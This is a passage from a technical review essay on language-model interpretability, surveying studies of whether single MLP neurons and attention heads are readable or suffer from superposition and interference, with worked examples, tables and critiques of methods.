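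The 90% cannot be compared directly with the 1.7% or the median of zero, because the three studies used different models, criteria and readers. The AI systems that now write explanations are also far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023. Better tools probably account for much of the improvement, but nobody has yet measured how much by applying one procedure and one threshold to all three models. A fair test would also include random directions, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' did. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, made such a comparison in Goodfire's companion paper of November 2026, which also studies how neurons affect the output.

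Other researchers have been cautious. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field, and estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers behind the sparse-probing study, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

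Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

An outside group has promised to test the 90% figure with a labelling study. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. These counts are compatible with single neurons being readable, but a reader of the largest model would have to work out the joint effect of hundreds of thousands of labelled neurons at every token. Cammarata considers it an open question how much combinations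 of neurons matter.

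## Studies of what single neurons do to the output

A neuron affects the rest of a model only through what it adds to the residual stream, so researchers can also interpret it by its effects. They can work out what its contribution does, or remove the neuron and record what goes wrong. Neurons can seem much more coherent when studied this way, because inputs that seem unrelated sometimes require the same output.

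### One output for unrelated inputs

In most recent language models, each MLP neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream and multiplies them to get its activation. Before the multiplication, one of the numbers, the gate, passes through a smooth variant of the ReLU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. If the gate is 3 and the other number is −2, the activation is about −5.7, but if the gate is −3 and the other number is 2, it is only about −0.3. The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream, so a negative activation reverses the vector. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", since the context determines how much of the vector enters the stream but can change its direction only by reversing it.

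Their example of a neuron that is easier to understand by its output is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. It adds "John" when a prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention John. The neuron seems to respond to a mix of computer security and the New Testament if judged by these two prompts, but it adds the same name in both cases.

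This kind of sharing need not cause errors, because "John" is the right output for both prompts. A neuron whose output vector promoted both "John" and "password" would be more of a problem, because it would promote "password" in response to a question about the Gospels. The "John" neuron would still give false alarms if an auditor used it to detect password cracking.

### Translating an output vector into words

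An output vector is a list of several thousand numbers, so researchers need a way to interpret it. The simplest method, the logit lens, multiplies the vector by the model's final matrix, which converts the last layer's stream into a score for each token. This assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Before scoring tokens, it estimates how the remaining layers would change the vector.

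A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final layer's stream changes when each number in an earlier layer's stream changes slightly. For layer ℓ, the J-lens uses the average

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over 1,000 prompts, every position t and every position t′ at or after t. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by J_ℓ and then by the final matrix gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of what the neuron promotes. Because the average includes later positions, these tokens need not be predictions of the next word. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

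Averaging separates a vector's general tendency from its use in one prompt, but it can hide effects that vary with context. If a vector raises the score of "bank" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average effect is zero and "bank" will not appear on the list. The standard lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the model, which includes the early layers where Gurnee and colleagues found the strongest signs of superposition.

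The lens is also subject to interference. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the lens's directions for different tokens must overlap. A vector that promotes one token will also raise the scores of tokens with nearby directions. The few highest-scoring words are therefore better evidence of the neuron's effects than the rest of the list, where minor effects are hard to distinguish from scores caused by overlap.

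### How often a neuron adds two concepts

Shone and Dunlap used the lens to revisit three objections to studying neurons: that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that representations change between layers, and that facts are spread across many neurons. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

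This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that a typical neuron adds unrelated concepts to the stream whenever it fires. Still, even a low rate can produce many unrelated contributions when many neurons are active. If 100,000 neurons mattered on a token and 1% of them added an unrelated concept, there would be 1,000 unwanted contributions. The rate also counts only contributions strong enough for someone to recognise as a concept, so it may miss weaker ones.

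Shone and Dunlap moved outputs between layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes neurons easier to study, because researchers do not need a separate dictionary for each layer. It also means that neurons in different layers write to the same set of directions, so a contribution from layer 5 can interfere with one from layer 20 unless a layer in between removes it.

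On facts, they found that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model give a wrong answer, and that these neurons generally represented related concepts. The objection was therefore right that facts are distributed, but the individual neurons could still be interpreted. Distributed facts limit what can be learned by removing neurons one at a time. Suppose the right answer scores 3 points more than its nearest rival, and three neurons each contribute 2 points to its score. Removing any one of them leaves the right answer ahead by 1, so each neuron looks dispensable, but removing any two puts the rival ahead. Tests of single neurons can therefore fail to predict the effect of removing several, even when the effects simply add up and there is no interference.

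### A few hundred neurons for one task

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the common belief among researchers that a computation traced through neurons would involve too many of them to be useful. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model had to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is", or "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" instead of "do". The second example is harder because a singular subject and a plural distractor are active together. For each of four sentence patterns, the team used 300 sentence pairs to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

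They scored the model by the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, and used two measures of a circuit's quality:

- **Faithfulness.** Fix everything outside the circuit at its average activation and see how much of the original preference remains. A perfect circuit scores 1. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4 and the model with every unit fixed has no preference, a circuit that prefers it by 3.6 scores 0.9.
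- **Completeness.** Fix the circuit itself at its averages and leave everything else running. A perfect circuit scores 0, because nothing outside it can do the task.

A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. The model has about 459,000 neurons at each token position. Neurons did about as well on these measures as units from sparse autoencoders, the trained dictionaries that many researchers use instead.

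Earlier comparisons favoured the dictionaries because they examined the MLP layer's output, after the neurons' contributions had been added together, and treated each coordinate of the stream as a unit. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to each neuron having its own nonlinear step, which the stream's coordinates lack.

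The researchers also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. The usual method averages gradients over several steps between two inputs and can be noisy in deep models. The new one replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation that matches the model on the input being studied, and it needs only one backward pass. With the older method, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of dictionary units, so part of the neurons' apparent disadvantage came from the estimation method. Neurons also did well when the researchers searched with single sentences instead of matched pairs, which is closer to how an auditor would have to work with ordinary text.

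These 200 neurons are not enough to write the sentence on their own. The average activations of the other neurons can still supply whatever the test sentences have in common, such as being in English and needing a verb. The score also compares only two verb forms, so it would not change if interference raised or lowered both equally or promoted a third word. The experiment shows that one narrow choice depends mostly on a few hundred neurons. It reveals little about what those neurons would do if a prompt required several unrelated choices at once.

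#### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", in the chat version of the same model. The search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top prediction in the way the label suggested. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the sixth group, "state", did not alter the top prediction.

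By adjusting one "say a capital" neuron alone, the researchers could change the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that the neuron takes part in the step from state to capital. The other 234 neurons from the search are harder to explain, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The neurons' descriptions came from the inputs that activate them, so they did not always match the neurons' effects on the output. For example, the group that promotes "Austin" includes a neuron described as responding to words ending in "un".

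### Removing most of the activations

Tigges and colleagues studied neurons in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations to zero in each forward pass, the loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2 nats per token, this increase would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6% on average.

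The test shows that most of the model's predictive performance depends on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons had most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their range. But different neurons activate weakly on different inputs, and one that is weak on a recipe may be essential on a legal contract, so the test does not identify 92.2% of neurons that could be permanently deleted.

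Removing the weak activations raised the loss, so they also had some value. But if some of them are interference and others carry useful information, removing them all at once improves some predictions and worsens others, and the average loss shows only the net effect. The result therefore puts a limit on how much weak activations help overall on ordinary text, but doesn't show how much interference they contain.

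Tigges and colleagues then examined what each neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons cause it to fire and which later neurons use its output. They grouped firings that worked in similar ways into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but they acknowledge that some are polysemantic. One neuron, for example, mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Its main mode may matter most on average, but someone testing the model on weather reports would need to know about the tornado mode.

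#### Testing the descriptions

AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions, which the researchers tested in several ways. In one test, a second model used each description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy, because a random passage is unlikely to resemble anything that activates the neuron. A description of the Colorado neuron could pass this test without specifying whether the neuron also responds to Utah.

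Predicting how strongly the neuron activates on each token is harder. The researchers removed a neuron, measured the damage to the model's predictions, and then replaced the missing activations with ones predicted from the description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the damage that they calculated a substitution could undo. For example, if removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 was recoverable, the predicted activations would recover about 0.0058. This is better evidence than a readable label because it tests how well activations predicted from the description can replace the real ones.

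The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This shows that they had found what the neurons respond to, and that even a very large sample of ordinary text does not show how strongly a neuron can fire. If a neuron's output vector overlaps slightly with the input vector of an unrelated neuron, doubling the first neuron's activation doubles the interference. Interference that is harmless in ten billion tokens could therefore matter on a text written to activate the first neuron.

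These tests evaluate one description at a time. Replacing the activations of thousands of neurons at once with their predicted values would show whether the remaining errors cancel out or build up. testingthewaters raises a similar concern about the choice of texts and suggests repeating the work on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. A 2.9% average increase on ordinary text does not rule out much larger failures on any of these.

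### More neurons in larger models

The 92.2% figure comes from one model. inneratom-ai measured how the result changes with model size across 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use every MLP neuron on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models.

| Dense family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
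|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every dense family, the larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

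For interference, the number of active neurons matters mainly relative to the width of the stream. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the width grows from 640 to 5,376 dimensions, and the number of needed neurons per dimension rises from about 22 to 53. But the number of layers also grows, from 18 to 62, so the number of needed neurons per dimension in an average layer falls from about 1.2 to 0.9. Whether the stream is more crowded in larger models therefore depends on how long each contribution stays in it, which these counts don't measure.

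inneratom-ai also found that the figure for Goodfire's model depends on what one counts. The 92.2% excluded the model's shared expert, a part of each MLP layer that runs on every token. Once that is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. If one ranks all the active neurons together, it needs 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. The model is still sparser by this measure than the largest Gemma 3, but the gap is smaller than it first appears.

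The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert processes only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons can seem specialised because their inputs are already similar. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective. The same may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, and inneratom-ai had not yet checked this.

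### Readable neurons and a shared stream

Linsefors thinks that transformers use superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. If so, one can accept much of this evidence without rejecting superposition altogether. She limits the claim to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity would not need compression anywhere.

Besides the noise that superposition in both the residual stream and the MLP layers would cause, Linsefors points to the stream's greater need for compression. The stream has to carry information for every later layer, while an MLP layer has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions (14,336 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). A network could in principle compute in superposition and then correct the errors, but she thinks this is probably not worthwhile. Training did produce a toy network that shared 50 neurons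 among 100 functions, but only after the loss was changed to penalise large errors more heavily.

Her remaining reason is empirical. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) broke the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces. They trained the pieces so that the model needs as few as possible on any input, and so that removing any combination of the others, even one chosen to do the most harm, barely changes the output. The method allows more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns, so it could have found more mechanisms in the MLP layers than there are neurons. Linsefors, who worked on the study, says it found fewer.

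One would expect this result if neurons are not computing in superposition, but the model is small and the method favours explanations with few pieces. If the method missed rare mechanisms or merged several into one, the count would be too low. The result also has to be reconciled with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that some early-layer neurons each fired on many unrelated phrases. Each of those neurons might turn out to have a common output across its phrases, like the "John" neuron, but the J-lens is a poor tool for checking this in early layers.

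Linsefors's picture fits most of the findings on single neurons, including Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job. It would also explain why Arora and colleagues found small circuits among the neurons and much larger ones among the coordinates of the stream. Even if every neuron had one clear job, all the neurons would still write to the same stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 112 neurons for each dimension of its stream, so their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Some of the overlap is useful, since several neurons may promote "John" for different reasons, but the rest can cause interference.

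Apart from any rescaling of the stream, each earlier neuron i shifts the reading of a later neuron with input vector r by aᵢ(wᵢ · r), where aᵢ is the earlier neuron's activation and wᵢ its output vector. Suppose 2,500 neurons unrelated to the later neuron's job each shift its reading by 0.02, up or down at random. The total shift would typically be about 1, which could be enough to make the later neuron fire or to keep it silent. Yet each individual shift would be too small to appear in a description of the earlier neuron or the later one. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* likewise argues that even a perfect list of features would leave unwanted connections, because the model writes and reads features through a narrow stream.

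Knowing what each output vector does by itself may also not be enough to predict what the vectors do together. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found pairs of vectors that each steered a language model towards one task when added to its activations separately, but towards an unrelated task when added together. He produced these vectors by optimisation, so the outputs of real neurons may not combine this way. Still, the result shows that a language model can respond to a sum of vectors in a way that nobody would predict from its response to each one alone.

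### Measuring interference between readable neurons

The studies of single neurons leave largely unresolved how much interference there is in the stream. To measure it, researchers could split a later neuron's reading into the contributions of individual earlier neurons. They would label each contribution as related or unrelated to the later neuron's function, without knowing the contribution's effect. They could then subtract the unrelated contributions from that neuron's reading alone, leaving them in the stream for the rest of the model, and check whether the neuron's firing and the model's loss changed.

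If readable neurons give a nearly complete account, this subtraction should have little effect, even on prompts that combine subjects that rarely occur together. If interference in the stream matters, the interference should affect when neurons fire, and removing harmful contributions should lower the loss. The labels would be the weak point, because a contribution that looks unrelated may be part of a computation that nobody has understood yet. Comparing models of different widths would help to distinguish interference from useful connections. Under the random-direction theory, interference from a fixed number of active features is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width should halve it, but there is no reason to expect a useful connection to shrink in this way.

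Testing Linsefors's claim about the neurons themselves would require a different measurement, of whether Shone and Dunlap's rate of 1% or less holds for weak activations as well as strong ones, and in the early layers. If weak activations often added concepts unrelated to a neuron's main function, and removing those additions improved predictions, there would be interference in the neurons too. If weak activations mostly had the same function as strong ones, with a smaller effect, interference would mainly occur in the stream. An auditor could then trust a neuron's description, but would still have to test what happens when many neurons write to the stream at once.

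## Studies of attention patterns

Attention heads read from the same residual stream as neurons, but each head compares the stream at pairs of positions to produce an attention pattern. For each token, the pattern gives the share of the head's attention that goes to that token and to each earlier one, with the shares adding up to 1. Patterns are easy to plot and sometimes easy to interpret. For example, a pattern might show that a head reads almost entirely from a person's name whenever the next word should be a name.

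An attention pattern shows which tokens a head reads from, but not why it reads from them or what it copies. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024 explains that a head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, while its value and output matrices determine how attending to a token changes the output. Two heads can therefore have identical patterns even if one makes the model more likely to repeat a name and the other makes it less likely.

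### The 2019 dispute over explanation

Researchers debated attention patterns before most of the work on transformer heads. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then used a single attention layer to weight the words. They compared the attention weights with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changed when they deleted a word, and usually found only a weak correlation. They also shuffled the attention weights, or searched for very different ones, while keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. The output often barely changed, so they argued that the original weights could not be *the* explanation for it.

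In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each input, whereas a real network computes all its weights with one set of parameters. They trained whole networks to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. They then imposed the weights from each network on a simpler model that processed every word separately, and the original weights worked better than the alternatives. On some datasets, equal weights for all words did about as well as learned ones, so those datasets could not be used to test whether attention explains predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether explanations have to be unique or only plausible.

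Both papers address whether the attention weights explain the output, but not which features produced the weights. In their networks, as in transformers, the vector at each word already contains information about other words by the time attention is applied, so a large weight on a word does not necessarily mean that the word itself mattered.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) shows how little an attention pattern can reveal about a head's effect in transformers. Xu gave three models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 identified "name-mover" heads, which attend from the last token to the correct name, and "S-inhibition" heads, which attend to the repeated name. In each model, Xu selected the five heads with the strongest pattern of each kind and replaced their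 outputs with averages. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with results for random heads in the same layers in brackets.

| Model | Name-mover pattern | S-inhibition pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) |
| OLMo 1B | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

Heads that attended to the correct name were important in OLMoE but apparently dispensable in Pythia. However, when Xu removed both groups of heads from Pythia together, accuracy fell by 53 points, while the effects of removing each group separately add up to only 26. Xu attributes this to redundant routes to the answer, which would produce the same result without any interference between features.

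### The score as a sum over pairs of features

To find out why a head attends to a token, one has to examine the scores behind the pattern. Let x be the stream vector at the token that is reading and y the vector at a token it might read from. The head's query matrix W_Q turns x into a short vector called the query, and its key matrix W_K turns y into another called the key. The score is their inner product:

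score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

If x is a sum of feature directions wᵢ with strengths fᵢ, and y is a sum of the directions wⱼ with strengths gⱼ, multiplying out gives

score = the sum, over all pairs i and j, of fᵢ gⱼ (W_Q wᵢ) · (W_K wⱼ)

Each term pairs one feature of the reading token with one feature of the other token. The last factor is the query-key virtual weight for that pair. The model then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total to get shares, a step called the softmax. (Most models also rescale the scores first, and many adjust them for the distance between tokens.)

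An attention head compresses features from the residual stream into a much smaller space before comparing them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions and each query or key has 128. Features that are perpendicular in the stream can therefore have nearly identical keys, so the angle between two features in the stream does not determine how they interact in the head.

An attention head can give the same score to different pairs of features, even when its queries and keys have only two dimensions. For example, the feature "a name comes next" might produce the query (2, 0), and "a place comes next" might produce (0, 2). If the key is (2, 0) for a name and (0, 2) for a place, then a name scores 4 when a name should come next, and a place also scores 4 when a place should.

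Suppose also that months, which are irrelevant to this head's function, happen to have the key (1.4, 1.4). Training could set that key to zero if it could adjust each feature's key separately, but it cannot do so for every feature once features outnumber the stream's dimensions. With one name, one place and one month to choose from, the scores are:

| Features of the reading token | Name | Place | Month | Largest share of attention |
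|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name comes next | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | name, 76% |
| A place comes next | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | place, 76% |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 5.6 | month, 71% |

The attention head works when either feature is active alone, but after "They named the ship after", where a name or a place could follow, it reads mainly from the month. Tests of single features would not reveal this fault, just as they would not for the pentagon of five features in a plane.

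Real heads have more dimensions, but they also add up more terms. With 100 active features on each token, a score has 10,000 terms. Suppose one pair matches perfectly and contributes 1, the other features have random directions and strength 1, and the head selects 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. The sum of the unrelated terms then varies from token to token with a standard deviation of about 0.32, twice the figure for a plain readout of the same stream. Among 1,000 competing tokens, the highest accidental score would typically be about 1.0, roughly as high as the real match. A trained head could reduce this noise by ignoring most of its 128 dimensions, but it would then have fewer left for other matches.

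The softmax removes some interference because adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. A term therefore matters only if it differs between the tokens the head could attend to. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits the score into four parts by separating the average query and key from what is specific to each token. Apart from effects of distance, the two parts that use the average key are the same for every candidate token, so they cannot affect where the head attends. On an example text, one pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other in the part that depends on both tokens.

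Such concentration may be a sign of a real match. In a toy model in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), a score broke down into a few large terms when at least one relevant pair of features was present, and into many terms otherwise. In heads of the Pythia language model that help with the Mary-and-John task, scores became more concentrated during training. But an accidental match can also be concentrated. In the two-dimensional example, the month's score of 5.6 comes from just two terms.

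### Attention superposition

According to the attention superposition hypothesis, a function can be spread over several attention heads and a head can take part in several functions, much as neurons may share features. Anthropic's first toy example of this, from 2023, turned out not to need superposition, because one head that copied and another that suppressed copying could do the task exactly.

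Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024 described a more convincing example. The researchers generated five attention patterns, each with its own rule for what to copy, and trained a model to reproduce their combined effect with two heads. The five functions formed a regular arrangement like those in the 2022 toy models, though usually only if each copying rule was sparse. Because the model received the five patterns ready-made and only had to mix them, the experiment provides no evidence that a real head could produce mixed patterns from its queries and keys.

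Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, looked for superposition in an 18-layer language model. They trained a multitoken transcoder, which imitates a layer using 100,000 features that can move between tokens. Each feature moves according to its own weighted mixture of the attention patterns of the layer's heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and its features more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. This would be expected if functions are spread over heads. But a feature that can use many heads also has more adjustable numbers, which should help somewhat even if functions are not spread this way. Jermyn and colleagues called the result a "moderate update" towards the hypothesis and asked readers to treat it as preliminary.

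They found signs of sharing across layers too. A dictionary trained on layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries with the same error. They had chosen these layers because both contained clear induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Two layers that do the same job would also need fewer features when described together, so duplication may account for part of the reduction.

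He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer with thousands of simpler units. Each unit writes along one direction, and only a few are active on any token. For Pythia-160M, they trained about 6,000 units per layer in place of 12 heads and allowed 64 to be active at once. They then calculated how many of the original heads it took to account for 90% of each unit's output. One head was enough for about half the units, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. (The main text of the paper gives the share spread over several heads as about 25%, which fits only the last group.)

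Some of this sharing looks like redundancy. One unit performs induction only for the word "you", and its output comes about equally from two induction heads, which seem to duplicate one function rather than each mix several. Finding many units in one head also does not prove that the head has many functions. Each unit can write only one direction, so a single unit cannot represent everything an induction head copies. The list by He and colleagues includes separate induction units for last names, abbreviations and Italian.

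Like the early-layer neurons that jointly identify a phrase, these units can represent something more precisely together than any one of them does alone. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 36 and 62, three units carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

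*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a tool for examining attention heads on ordinary text, gives the clearest case of one head with unrelated functions. Earlier research had labelled a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku by its role in tracking line width, for which it attends from one line break to the previous one. On a wider range of text, the head also linked the parts of split words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and of years, which the model splits into "1" and "776". The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. They probably interfere little, because no token is a line break, the end of a word and three digits of a year at once. Even so, testing only line breaks would have revealed just one of the head's functions.

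### Methods that go behind the pattern

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied the sum over pairs to Claude 3.5 Haiku to explain its attention patterns, which earlier attribution graphs had taken as given. They used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, a constant bias and an error, and ranked the resulting terms by size.

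A single attention score often has several causes. Given a text about visiting Aunt Mary Sue that ends with "Aunt Mary", Haiku continued with "Sue". The relevant heads matched the feature for "Mary" with the feature for "token after 'Mary'", and separately matched features for the names of aunts and uncles on the two tokens. Matches between the two pairs, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, were weak. In a similar prompt about Aunt Sally, removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of selected heads made Haiku predict generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

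Other heads seemed to check whether two features belonged together. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads scored the combination of "yellow" and "banana" positively, and another set scored it negatively. For a red banana, the signs reversed. Weakening "yellow" and adding "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. An attention pattern alone would show only that some heads were reading from "banana".

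Features can also explain attention that seems senseless from the tokens alone. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The pair of features that contributed most to the attention score was an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambia feature. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambia features onto "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the share of attention on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

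This fits a broader tendency of the head to link places that do not belong together. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed four cities in a country and one elsewhere, the country's token attended most to the foreign city. The cosine similarity between the residual stream vectors for a country and its own cities averaged 0.17, but the similarity between the country's query and those cities' keys was −0.47. Estimating interference from angles in the residual stream would therefore have given the wrong sign for this head. Luger and colleagues could not explain everything else the head did, including some of its behaviour on places.

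#### What remains unexplained

Errors in the feature dictionary affect both the query and the key. If the features captured 80% of the relevant part of each, pairs of features would account for only 64% of the score. Kamath and colleagues give no overall figure for this error. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they showed that heads used a "correct answer" feature to select 1945, but the error terms hid much of how the model had computed that feature.

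Explaining a token's score does not fully explain its share of attention, because the share also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Their method can calculate those scores, including negative terms that reduce attention to a token, but a person still has to search through them for the important ones.

A dictionary trained on the residual stream may describe features that hardly affect attention. An alternative is to train dictionaries on the queries and keys themselves. *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* describes a pair of these, called key- and query-transcoders, which learn to reproduce the attention pattern rather than the raw scores. Much of the variation in raw scores is irrelevant to the pattern. If the best token scores 8, for example, tokens that score −2 and −6 both get almost no attention, so a dictionary trained to reproduce the difference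 between them would waste capacity.

Jermyn and colleagues tried a stricter version in which each query feature could interact with only one key feature. They struggled to bring the normalised squared error down to 0.25 with far fewer active features than the head had dimensions. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the fit, and adding more did not improve it. They suspected that many matches need several dimensions and cannot be reduced to a reasonable number of single pairs. If they are right, a list of pairs may break one operation into many pieces. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, allow for this by looking for small subspaces in which queries and keys align, instead of pairs of single directions.

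Researchers can also change a model to make its attention easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this with further training that makes attention sparse. When the model had to give the opposite of "large", a small set of heads carried the information between tokens. The researchers traced these heads' attention partly to features for "large" and "opposite" at the token the heads read from. As with weight-sparse transformers, the results do not measure how much interference an ordinary model has.

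### Useful matches and accidental ones

A breakdown of the score shows which pairs of features made a head attend to a token, but not whether the match was useful. The Zambia feature on the word "a" would have looked like interference to anyone who did not know about the head's other behaviour. Luger and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. Its key matrix gave nearly the same key to features that were almost perpendicular in the stream, including "correct answer" and other markers of relevant content. Their best guess was that the head has one general function, finding content the model is about to repeat, but they could not define it precisely enough to test.

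Researchers could apply the loss-based test for interference weights here by subtracting a single pair's contribution from the score and recalculating the shares. But other heads could hide the effect. Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3–10% of Haiku's heads to stop it from repeating "Sally", apparently because later heads compensated. When they held the other heads' patterns fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

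Explanations of individual examples can also fail to predict behaviour on new ones. For the head that links the two parts of a year, every breakdown that Luger and colleagues examined paired "1" with the three digits after it, which suggested that the head would work for all years from 1000 to 1999. When they tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

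## Tests of trained probes and sparse dictionaries

Training a network sets the weights of its neurons and attention heads. A researcher can instead train a new readout, either a linear probe for one property or a sparse autoencoder for all of a layer's features at once. Both can reduce the effect of interference, but each introduces its own errors.

### How a probe cancels overlaps

A probe for texts about hacking computes v · h + b, where h is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, and converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts v and b so that the probabilities match the labels. The researcher then scores the probe on new texts, often by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

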